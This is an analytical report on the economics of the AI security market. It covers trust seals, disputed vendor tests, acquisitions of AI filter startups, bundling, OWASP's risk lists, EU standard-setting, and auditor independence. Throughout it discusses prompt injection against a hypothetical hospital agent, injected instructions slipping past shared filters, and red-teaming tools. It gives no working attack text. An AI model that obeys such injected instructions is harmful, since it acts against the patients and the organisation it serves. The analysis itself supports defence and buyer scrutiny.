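Sites with TRUSTe's seal tended to be worse because bad sites had more reason to want it and little stopped them from getting it, not because the seal changed them. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and by one account it had revoked two certificates in ten years. From January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. Complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test, but certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

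Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests also went beyond TRUSTe's rules, which didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow the rules and still fail the tests. Edelman answers that visitors take a seal as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result, because turning away 12% of applicants doesn't produce a better-than-average group if the applicants were much worse than average.

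Sites with a rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, which belonged to a network of business bureaus, did better. Only 3 of the 287 failed the tests, although the sample is too small to establish that they were safer than sites without a seal. The two certifiers charged similar fees, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and up to $7,000 at BBBOnLine. But BBBOnLine's seal was harder for bad sites to get, because it examined applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

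BBBOnLine, the stricter seal, was less successful commercially. It reported only 631 certificates in total, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. TRUSTe grew from 28 sites in January 1998 to 1,554 in January 2006, while the share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from zero to 3.4%, based on Edelman's method of judging earlier members by their later behaviour. Later members could benefit from the trust that reputable early members had earned for TRUSTe's seal.

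Security seals had a similar problem. *Clubbing Seals*, by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, studied ten companies in 2014 that scanned websites for weaknesses and supplied a seal for $84 to $2,388 a year. The researchers built an online shop with twelve known flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the companies. Two of the eight found no flaws, and the best found five of the eleven it claimed to look for.

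The same study matched 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed sites of similar popularity and type. Of nine signs of careful or careless security, only three differed significantly, and two of those favoured the unsealed sites. The researchers also asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission to attack them by hand for one working day. Nine agreed, and seven of these had severe flaws. Nine volunteers are a poor sample, but the flaws weren't subtle. One certified shop returned a database error because the researchers' message contained the apostrophe in "don't", which suggests that an attacker could have inserted database commands the same way.

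Most of the companies hid a site's seal when the site failed its scan, so visitors never saw a bad result. But attackers could identify failing sites by checking each day which seals had disappeared.

Buyers had no good way to compare the ten scanners. More than four fifths of the seals that Van Goethem and colleagues found came from Norton and McAfee, both famous for antivirus software. The researchers saw no relation between a seal's price and its popularity, and attributed its popularity to brand recognition.

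### Tests that vendors can fight or leave

Independent product tests could guide buyers better than brands do. Testers have tried this for years with older security products, mainly software that detects intruders on a company's computers, and vendors have resisted in several ways.

The worst quarrel over a product test was between NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, and CrowdStrike, one of the largest security vendors. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in 2016 for private tests, then withdrew because it thought the work was poor. NSS Labs got the software through a reseller and tested it anyway. CrowdStrike sued, but a court refused to block the report, and NSS Labs published a poor grade in February 2017. Two years later, as part of a confidential settlement, NSS Labs retracted the result and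 apologised. It admitted that the test was incomplete and that it hadn't properly turned on the product's attack blocking.

CrowdStrike therefore had a fair complaint, but a vendor can use the same tactics against an accurate test. In 2018 NSS Labs brought an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, a testing-standards body with vendor members. According to TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had organised a boycott and written licences that stopped it from buying their products for public tests. It also objected to a draft standard that would have testers tell vendors their methods in advance, which it compared to handing out the answers. AMTSO said that testing to a standard would assure customers that tests were fair. A judge dismissed the claims, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown harm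 to the market, and NSS Labs dropped the case instead of amending it.

By then NSS Labs had changed how it published results. Its 2019 report hid the names of vendors with low scores, a policy its chief executive called "promote, not demote". Buyers could see which vendors had done well, but couldn't tell whether the others had failed or hadn't been tested. The company closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, but in TechTarget's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, former employees said its troubles had started earlier. A testing company now uses the name again.

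MITRE, a non-profit that does much of its work for the US government, runs a gentler test. Each year it imitates particular groups of attackers, which it names beforehand, and records what each product detects. It doesn't rank the products, and vendors choose whether to take part. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

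Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all dropped out of MITRE's security product evaluations in 2025. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to put its engineers on other work, and the other two gave similar reasons. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that the test takes a lot of staff time and may have become too hard. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes an engineering director at CrowdStrike who called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of better security.

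In theory, a voluntary test can work if buyers assume the worst about every vendor that stays out. The best vendor would take part, then the second best would join to avoid being mistaken for a bad one, and so on down the list. But few buyers will conclude that Microsoft makes one of the worst products on the market because it skipped a test. A famous vendor can stay out with little harm to its reputation, and may even have good reason to. Palo Alto Networks announced its withdrawal while advertising 100% detection in the two previous rounds, a record that it could not have improved in another round but could have lost.

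The scores had also stopped showing which products were better. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports average detection rates of 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. In 2024, two thirds of the vendors detected less than half of the attack steps. By 2025 the weaker vendors had left the test, and the average was almost 100%. Some vendors had also tuned their products to the test, for example by raising an alert for nearly everything. CrowdStrike and Sophos both reported full detection in 2025, so a hospital that compared only those scores would have thought the two products equal. But Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that CrowdStrike had produced a handful of alerts per attack and Sophos hundreds. Sophos also blocked harmless activity.

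SE Labs, a British testing company, is running a new six-month test called PIVOT that may do better. Participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. SE Labs follows each attack to the end to see whether a product stopped it or only detected it, and analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before publication in January 2027. Participating vendors see their results early, which helps them fix weaknesses.

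None of these tests was designed to measure AI filters. But several of the vendors involved have since bought companies that make such filters, so they will also decide whether to submit those products for testing.

### The acquisitions

Large security vendors got most of their AI products by acquiring other companies. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, written in autumn 2025, lists eight deals in 18 months. CRN's *10 Big Cybersecurity Acquisition Deals In 2025* (2025) covers several of them, and Curry's *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (2026) adds deals from spring 2026. In the table, "est." marks an estimated or approximate price.

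| Date | Buyer | Company bought | What it sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Tests of AI models | $500m est. |
| 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | Monitoring of exposure to AI attacks | $105m est. |
| July 2025 (completed) | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for models and AI applications | $650m (Forrester) or $700m (CRN) |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Monitoring of staff use of AI | $180m (CRN) or $250m est. (Forrester) |
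| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Runtime filter | $300m est. |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Runtime filter | $260m |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Runtime filter | $180m |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Control of AI use | Undisclosed; $300–350m est. |
| November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX | Automated red teaming | Undisclosed |
| Early 2026 | CrowdStrike | Seraphic | Browser security | $400m est. |
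| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Tests of models and agents | Undisclosed |
| Spring 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Monitoring of AI tools on staff computers | $400m |
| Spring 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | Gateway between agents and models | No price reported |

Some of the prices are uncertain because companies often announce a deal without giving one, as Orrick's *AI Security Pioneer Protect AI To Be Acquired by Palo Alto Networks* (2025) did for its client. Even so, the eight deals on Forrester's list total roughly $2.5 billion, not far below Gartner's figure of $2.8 billion for worldwide spending on securing AI in 2026. None of these companies can have had more than a small share of that market, so the buyers were paying for expected growth.

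The acquirers also wanted to gain staff and save time, because specialists who can build an equivalent product are hard to hire and customers were already asking for one. According to Forrester, the acquirers' most important motive was to avoid being "the only major player without an AI security story". This resembles the herding that Grigg described among customers, because once several large vendors have an AI filter, the others need one whether or not anyone can show how well it works.

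The start-ups also had reasons to sell. Forrester mentions tight customer budgets and national rules about where suppliers must store data and employ people, which a small company can't meet in every country. Hidden quality is another reason, because a better filter earns little extra if buyers can't see the difference. The same filter is easier to sell under the name of a vendor that hospitals already use, so it can be worth more to Check Point or Palo Alto Networks than to its founders, even if the new owner doesn't improve it.

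### What a bundle does to a better rival

A vendor that owns both a firewall and an AI module, such as a filter, can sell them together. Suppose it has two customers. The first values the firewall at 100 and the AI module at 30. The second values the firewall at 70 and the AI module at 60. Supplying another copy of either product costs the vendor nothing.

If the vendor sells the products separately, its best price for the firewall is 70, which both customers pay, for 140 in all. It earns another 60 from the module, either by charging 30, which both customers pay, or by charging 60, which only the second pays, bringing the total to 200. But each customer values the two products together at 130, so the vendor can earn 260 by selling them only as a bundle at that price.

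If the vendor had been charging 30 for the module, all of the extra 60 is value that its customers used to keep. If it had been charging 60, the bundle also does some good, because the first customer now gets a module it previously went without. The vendor's gain depends on the two customers having opposite tastes. If one customer valued the firewall at 100 and the module at 60, and the other valued them at 70 and 30, the bundle would earn 200, the same as separate sales.

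Now a start-up offers an AI module worth 20 more to each customer than the vendor's own, and it needs 60 in revenue to cover its costs. If the vendor sells its products separately, at 70 for the firewall and 30 for the AI module, both customers can keep the firewall and buy the start-up's module instead. They will pay up to almost 50 each, so the start-up can earn nearly 100. If they have already bought the bundle, they own the vendor's module, so the start-up can charge only for the improvement. That brings in 20 from each customer, or 40 in total, which doesn't cover its costs.

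The vendor could also have driven out the start-up by giving its module away, but it would have lost 60 in revenue. The bundle also drives out the start-up and brings in more money. A customer could still leave when its contract comes up for renewal, but it would have to replace its firewall as well.

It is less clear how far real vendors price this way. Forrester told customers in 2025 that they would get AI features inside the firewalls and other products they already used, and advised them to ask whether the features would be "bundled or sold separately". Neil MacDonald, an analyst at Gartner, told CRN that very large mergers make it "difficult for some of these smaller players to compete effectively". Specialists such as HiddenLayer and NeuralTrust still sell AI security on its own.

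Bundling also makes quality harder to see. A stand-alone filter has its own price and renewal date, so a disappointed customer can drop it. If a hospital chose a suite for its firewall, the detection rate of the filter included in it has little influence on whether the hospital renews. The vendor then has less reason to improve the filter and less to gain from a separate test of it.

### What buyers gain

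Consolidation has benefits, including some for safety. A vendor that controls logins, network traffic and employees' computers can, at least in principle, limit what a customer's AI agent has permission to do, which a company that sells only filters can't. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $25 billion for CyberArk, whose software manages who may use which systems. Palo Alto Networks gave control over AI agents' privileges as one of its reasons.

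A hospital with two security staff also gains from having fewer products. They have to install, update and monitor each tool, and check its alerts on another screen. Until a vendor has integrated a start-up's product with its own, though, the customer still has two products under one name. Forrester expects the AI start-ups to be easier to absorb than most acquisitions because they are small and run in the cloud, but stresses that this is only a hope.

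Large vendors also see attacks on thousands of customers and can use what they learn from one to protect the rest. They are less likely to run out of money halfway through a contract. Because the AI module comes with a product the hospital already buys, it reaches places that would never have bought a filter separately. For such a hospital, the realistic choice may be between a mediocre filter and no filter.

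Customers can get these benefits without taking the quality of the parts on trust. A vendor could sell a suite and still let outsiders test the AI filter alone and publish the results. Large customers are best placed to insist on this, and they have the most influence before they sign a contract.

### When an AI developer owns the test

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo differs from the other deals because the buyer makes the models that the product tests. Promptfoo attacks a model or an agent with simulated prompt injections and jailbreaks, and tries to make it leak data. Curry reports that OpenAI will merge Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI applications.

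A developer has good reasons to own such a tool. It wants to find weaknesses before customers do, it knows its models better than anyone else, and it can make testing easily available to people who would otherwise skip it. For example, a hospital building an agent on Frontier may now test the agent simply because the platform includes the tool.

But the result now comes from a company with a stake in it. Whoever maintains a testing tool decides which attacks it includes, how often it adds new ones and what counts as a pass. An owner that also sells a model could favor that model without falsifying anything, for instance by more frequently updating the attacks it resists. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this. Promptfoo developed as an open-source project, and as long as the code stays open, outsiders can read the attacks and run them on competing models. The risk is greater with parts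 that run only on OpenAI's servers. A company that uses them to test a model from one of OpenAI's competitors might also reveal that model's weaknesses to OpenAI.

The practical effect on the hospital is modest. A good Promptfoo result for an agent built on an OpenAI model is now closer to a manufacturer's own test than to an independent one, and the hospital's insurer should treat it that way.

Developers also influence the security market by deciding who gets a new model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, gave an unreleased model to a chosen group that included CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had an equally capable model. That is a sound reason for limiting access, and companies whose software runs on millions of machines are sensible partners. But large vendors with early access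 can also learn how the new model attacks and adjust their products while smaller competitors wait for the release. A vendor that depends on such invitations may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about the developer.

### One supplier, one failure

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The software had deep access to each machine so that it could stop attacks, and so many organisations used it that one mistake reached them all on the same day.

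When customers share a supplier, their failures are more likely to happen together, even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI filter that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the filters fail independently, about one hospital a year has a failure, and more than five in the same year would be extremely rare. If all 100 use the same filter and it fails everywhere at once, 99 years in 100 have no failures, and in the other year the filter fails at every hospital. Patients then can't go to the hospital down the road, and an insurer that covers all the hospitals faces 100 claims at once.

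A bad update to an AI filter might block every message, which staff would notice within minutes, or let every message through, which they might not notice for weeks. A shared filter also helps attackers, because an injected instruction that gets past it at one hospital will probably get past it at other hospitals that use it. Using different vendors would reduce this risk but not remove it, since different filters miss many of the same attacks.

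CrowdStrike stayed in the market after the outage. Fourteen months later, it announced that it would buy Pangea and Onum, a data company, for a combined $550 million. Customers may have kept its product because they thought it was good enough despite the outage, or because replacing it was too much trouble, and it's impossible to tell which from sales figures alone.

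## How vendors and advisers decide which AI risks get managed

A hospital has to decide it needs a runtime filter before it compares products. Few hospitals employ anyone who could work out on their own which AI risks are worth spending money on, so they rely on published lists and the market reports, checklists and questionnaires built around them. People who sell remedies for these risks write or sponsor much of this material. Prompt injection, the attack hidden in the hospital's referral letter, shows how a listed risk becomes something organisations budget for.

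### First on the list, rare in the records

The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP published the third edition in August 2026 and that practitioners again put prompt injection first. If OWASP had ranked risks only by recorded incidents, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. Misinformation (here, false or misleading output that looks credible enough to act on) ranks seventh, though it is among the most frequent risks in the incident data.

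OWASP says few successful prompt injection attacks reach a public database because security teams work hard to prevent them. That may be right, and some victims may also record an attack under its result, such as leaked data. But the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing companies that defend against prompt injection with similar companies that don't, and a public count of incidents doesn't allow that comparison.

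### Who writes the lists

OWASP's list began in May 2023 with a small group of volunteers. By spring 2025 the project had more than 600 contributing experts from over 130 companies, according to Trend Micro, a security vendor that sponsors it. Several leading contributors work for vendors. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, which sells security software (OWASP, 2026). Another contributor, Rock Lambros, directs AI standards at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents.

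In September 2026, F5 and WitnessAI became gold sponsors of an OWASP project. Earlier sponsors include Lakera and Prompt Security. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* offers sponsors joint webinars, a badge for their websites and their logo in every document the project produces. It also states that sponsorship "does not impact project governance".

There is no sign that a sponsor has paid to have a risk ranked higher. Vendors could still influence the ranking unintentionally, because someone who works all week on attacks against agents will sincerely consider them important, and an employer that sells protection against those attacks has a reason to pay for the time. But for prompt injection, OWASP mainly advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. That advice doesn't particularly suit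 companies that sell filters.

Industry also plays a large part in the other main sources of guidance. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, grew out of a 2020 project by MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations. The Coalition for Secure AI, which develops shared security practices, started in 2024 with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among its founders. The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association whose members include many cloud and security vendors. These bodies draw on each other's work. The 2026 OWASP list, for example, refers to ATLAS. If a hospital finds prompt injection in several of these sources, it therefore can't treat each one as an independent judgment that the risk matters.

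### From the list to a purchase

A risk needs a matching type of product before anyone can budget for it. OWASP's *Solutions Reference Guide (Q2–Q3 2025)* (2025) links the risks on its lists to open-source and commercial products, and describes new product types such as "LLM Firewalls". OWASP's online directory, the *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, labels each product with the numbers of the risks it addresses. Cisco's entry has five, including LLM01 (prompt injection). OWASP says that the directory isn't an endorsement. The numbers don't measure how well a product works, so a filter that catches 2% of attacks could have the same number as one that catches 95%.

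Analyst firms also define product categories, and many large companies use them when deciding what to buy. Gartner counts spending on AI application security and on gateways separately, which gives a security manager a recognised category under which to buy a filter. Gartner also forecasts that most successful attacks on agents will exploit prompt injection or weak access controls, which gives the manager a reason to spend the money.

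Gartner and Forrester sell research subscriptions and advice to companies that buy technology and companies that make it. They also charge vendors for the right to distribute reports in which the vendors do well. A vendor doesn't have to be a client to appear in a ranking, but the firms' income comes partly from companies they judge. In *NetScout v. Gartner* (2020), a networking company unhappy with its ranking alleged that Gartner favoured vendors that bought its services. The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled for Gartner because a ranking is an opinion, without deciding whether the allegation was true.

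A good ranking can also help sell products the analysts didn't rank. CrowdStrike advertises its position in a 2026 Gartner report at the top of a web page about the OWASP list. The report covers endpoint protection, software that guards computers and other devices, so it provides no evidence about CrowdStrike's AI filter.

Checklists turn a risk into something a company must show it has dealt with. OWASP publishes a "crosswalk" that connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks, so a compliance officer may have to report on prompt injection even if they have never heard of it. OWASP Hub's *OWASP GenAI Security*, an index of the project's work, also lists governance checklists and criteria for choosing a red-teaming vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a set of AI controls with a matching questionnaire that customers can send to suppliers.

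The questionnaire stage is the hardest to document, because companies rarely publish the questions they send or the answers they get. A hospital might ask a supplier whether it screens its agent's inputs for prompt injection. The supplier can truthfully answer yes even if its filter is weak. The hospital would learn much more by asking for the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate and the test used to measure it, but it would need someone who could interpret the answer.

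Vendors then describe their products in the list's terms. Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* presents the company's products as addressing nine of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list, including prompt injection. For the remaining risk, misinformation, the company promises future tools to check whether outputs are accurate.

### The European standards committee

In the European Union, an industry-written document can also have legal force. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as risk management, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing those standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission approves a standard and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

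CEN and CENELEC don't publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct it by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. The group added people whom others had described as taking part, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles. It identified 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
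|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it couldn't confirm everyone's membership. It sees no reason to suspect bias in who reports their membership online, but consultants may be more likely than civil servants to advertise theirs, because a seat on the committee can help them attract clients.

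In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, acknowledged that industry was still the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission cited a questionnaire that a task group within the committee had sent out in March 2025.

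Both counts could be accurate. Corporations make up 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, and a majority only when combined with consultants. If the questionnaire counted some consultants as independents, the majority could shift to the other side even with the same members. Outsiders can't check this because the results are on a platform for committee members. How consultants are classified matters because they don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

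Head counts are also a poor measure of influence. One official told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work of a national AI committee and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three of the national delegations, which hold the votes. The EU-funded organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote, though the small-business group leads the working group for the risk management standard.

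A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is better evidence of what industry wanted and whether it got it. According to an unnamed expert who took part, large American technology companies pushed for the committee to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. The Commission found it unsuitable, partly because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A hospital could reduce the first kind of risk by insuring itself against lawsuits, without making its patients safer. The committee began a separate European standard, but Corporate Europe Observatory says the dispute delayed its work by more than a year.

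The European Ombudsman closed the complaint about the committee in November 2026, and the case record published with the European Commission's (2026) reply lists the outcome as no maladministration. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman still called for more openness.

### What practitioners can do faster

Practitioners' best defence of their role is that they know how attacks work and can share that knowledge quickly. JTC 21 has existed since June 2021 and the Commission formally requested AI standards in 2023, but none had been approved for the AI Act by February 2026. OWASP's volunteers started later, and by that date had published two editions of their main list and a separate list for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The 2026 edition was downloaded more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours.

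A volunteer list is easier to finish because it has no legal force and needs no votes from national delegations. This matters to organizations such as a hospital that deployed an agent in 2024 and needed advice then. According to a post on the Cloud Security Alliance's site, a common list benefits the whole industry, and it probably helps people who would otherwise each use their own terms.

The Commission makes a similar case for including industry on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted it to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that govern the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that these rules would exclude companies that make AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. Needing their expertise is a good reason to let those companies take part, but not to keep their names secret.

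It is less clear how much the advice has improved security. Downloads show demand for the list but not whether people follow it, and prompt injection problems were still common in the applications BreachLock tested.

### Software for managing AI risk

AI governance software helps a company keep track of its AI systems, assign people to assess their risks, and collect evidence that it has followed the relevant rules. Some tools also measure the systems, for example by testing whether they treat groups of people differently. A faulty measurement can be worse than none, because it produces a record that the company has dealt with the problem.

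In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed governance tools from around the world. More than 38% of the tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that academic research had found problematic. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the sample as 18 tools, so the figure corresponds to seven. Some of the seven may only have mentioned a measure, so VentureBeat's description, "faulty fixes", is too strong for the group as a whole.

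One of the measures adapts the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines. Under that rule, it is a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If a hospital's agent offers urgent appointments to 50% of English-speaking callers and 42% of Spanish-speaking callers, the ratio is 84% and the agent passes. But if the Spanish-speaking callers are sicker on average, the agent could still be turning away many who need urgent care. The other two measures, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, and their explanations can be misleading.

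Kaye and Dixon sampled tools that governments and international organisations had published or promoted, including guidance documents and questionnaires as well as software, so the 38% figure isn't a failure rate for commercial governance platforms. Those platforms might share some of the weaknesses, though, because the sample included methods from Microsoft, IBM and Google, whose code other developers can often reuse.

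### Risks without a paying buyer

Critics suspect that this trade favours risks that customers will pay to reduce, such as data leaks and breaches of regulations, over harm to outsiders. An example shows why it might. Suppose a product costs a hospital $30,000 a year and halves a risk that has a 1% chance of happening each year. If the risk is a data leak that would cost the hospital $8 million, the product is worth $40,000 a year to the hospital, so the hospital buys it. If the risk is instead an AI failure that would do $100 million of damage, of which only $1 million would fall on the hospital, the product is worth $500,000 a year to everyone together but only $5,000 to the hospital, so the hospital doesn't buy it.

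OWASP's list fits this pattern in part. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives all ten categories. Most are weaknesses an attacker could use against the company running the application, such as poisoned training data or insecure suppliers. None is about a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The main reason may be that OWASP writes for people who build applications on top of models, and they can do little about either danger. Model developers can do more, and the EU's code of practice for them does include loss of control. The code exists because the AI Act called for one, and academics chaired the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that AI developers had too much influence over the code, yet it covers a risk that few customers would buy protection against.

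Misinformation is a fairer test of the critics' argument, because it is on OWASP's list and most of the harm can fall on outsiders. If the hospital's agent tells a patient to double a dose, the patient is the first to be harmed. Misinformation ranks much lower on the list than its frequency in the incident data would suggest, and it was the one gap in Trend Micro's coverage. Both facts support the critics, but they may have other explanations. Checking whether an answer is true is harder than spotting a leaked card number, and many security teams don't consider it their job. Some vendors, including Amazon, do sell such checks.

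Some products that companies buy to protect themselves also protect outsiders. Excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in 2026. Companies will pay to prevent it because an agent can delete their files, and vendors such as Zenity sell tools for this. The same limits also restrain an agent that would otherwise harm someone outside the company, at least within that company's systems.

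Data leaks are the best evidence that organizations can have reason to pay for protection against a risk to outsiders. Much of the harm from a hospital's leak falls on patients, but sensitive information disclosure ranks second on OWASP's list and nearly every vendor offers protection against it. Hospitals buy that protection partly because, under privacy law, they can be fined for a leak and required to notify patients. Legal liability could have the same effect for the $100 million failure in the example. If the hospital were liable for another $7 million of the damage, the product would be worth $40,000 a year to it, and it would have reason to buy.

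## Advisory firms that sell both advice and assurance

A hospital may pay a firm for advice on managing an AI risk, and the same firm may later offer to assure outsiders that the risk is under control. The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are best placed to sell both services because they audit the accounts of most large listed companies and also have big consulting businesses. McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Accenture compete with them for advisory work but don't audit accounts.

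### How advisers earn money from AI

An advisory firm can earn fees at every stage of a client's use of AI, by helping the client decide where to use it, connecting a model to the client's systems, retraining staff, and writing the policies and controls. BCG (2026) calls AI "a significant and fast-growing share of our work".

Consultancies get much of their installation work through alliances with AI developers. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI enlisted the four consultancies in February 2026 to help sell Frontier, its platform for AI agents. According to Research Live's *OpenAI teams up with consulting giants to expand enterprise AI*, each firm will invest in a dedicated practice and in certified teams. "Certified" here means the consultants have trained on a developer's products.

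The Big Four have similar deals. Anthropic's *Deloitte will make Claude available to 470,000 people across its global network* (2025) describes the two companies' plan to train and certify 15,000 Deloitte staff on Anthropic's model, Claude. PwC (2026) plans to do the same for 30,000 of its own. In May 2026 KPMG (2026) built Claude into the platform it uses to serve clients, and Anthropic named it a preferred consultant for private equity firms. Two days later EY (2026) and Microsoft announced that they would jointly invest more than $1 billion to help clients use AI throughout their businesses. Some firms also resell AI products. In 2024 PwC became the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large companies.

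A firm that has trained thousands of people to install AI earns little by telling a client, such as a hospital, that it doesn't need any. If the firm has alliances with several AI developers, it can still recommend the model that suits the client best. Quinn, in *OpenAI Taps Consulting Giants to Fast‑track Enterprise AI*, notes that all four of OpenAI's new partners already had deals with its rivals.

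### Assurance joins the list

The accounting firms began selling assurance of AI systems in 2025. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports that they hoped to repeat their success in checking companies' environmental and social claims. PwC's American firm launched its service a day after that article appeared. PwC (2025) called it the first of its kind and offered to examine the fairness, robustness and governance of clients' AI systems.

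Some firms separate advice from assurance more clearly than others. PwC UK (2025) describes its formal assurance, which follows international professional standards, as "distinct from" its existing advisory services. Deloitte (2026) announced an expanded service in August that it describes as "combining advisory and assurance services". The offer includes AI strategy, redesigning a client's controls, building safeguards into AI products with technology companies, and SOC reports. The list shows that one sales team can offer all of these services, but not that Deloitte assures its own work, because a client could buy them at different times or buy only one.

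KPMG's range is just as broad. Inside Public Accounting's *KPMG Launches AI Trust Services* (2025) describes advisory services built on software from ServiceNow, a KPMG alliance partner. Bramwell's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (2025) reports that KPMG added model testing and formal assurance to the same suite four months later. KPMG's *Building trust into AI and AI agents from day one* describes a single service that includes both setting up a client's AI controls and reporting on such controls.

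KPMG also buys assurance. In August 2026 it became the first Big Four firm with an AI agent certified to AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (KPMG, 2026). The agent, aIQ Capture, underwent more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection and attempts to make it state falsehoods. The announcement gives no pass rate. The certificate covers one KPMG product and is little evidence of KPMG's ability to assess other companies' products.

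As part of the same deal, KPMG joined the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps to shape AIUC-1. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the company that owns the standard, spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". Neither party has explained what that means. If KPMG began assessing clients against AIUC-1, it would earn fees from a standard that it helps to shape and whose owner has certified a KPMG product. It would then have a reason to promote the standard and little reason to criticise it. But KPMG has been through an assessment itself, so it knows what the tests involve and could help to improve them.

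### Five threats to independence

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA)'s international code of ethics lists five threats to an assessor's independence. All five arise if a firm provides assurance on an AI system it installed. Suppose a firm installs a hospital's telephone agent for $2 million, writes its controls, and maintains it for $500,000 a year. The hospital's insurer then wants assurance that the controls work, and the firm offers to provide it for $100,000.

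*Self-interest* is the threat that the assessor's financial or other interests will sway its judgment. If a harsh report carried a 20% risk of losing the maintenance contract, the assessor would expect to lose $100,000 in the first year alone, as much as the whole assurance fee.

*Self-review* means judging one's own earlier work. Suppose one of the firm's controls requires a nurse to check every call in which the agent mentions a medicine, and software finds those calls by searching for the drug names on a list. The firm's assessors could confirm that nurses checked every call the software found, but they would be less likely than an outsider to ask which drugs are missing from the list, because the people who wrote it already believe it is complete. If the assessors did find a gap, reporting it would mean admitting that the firm had sold the hospital a defective control, and the hospital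 might sue.

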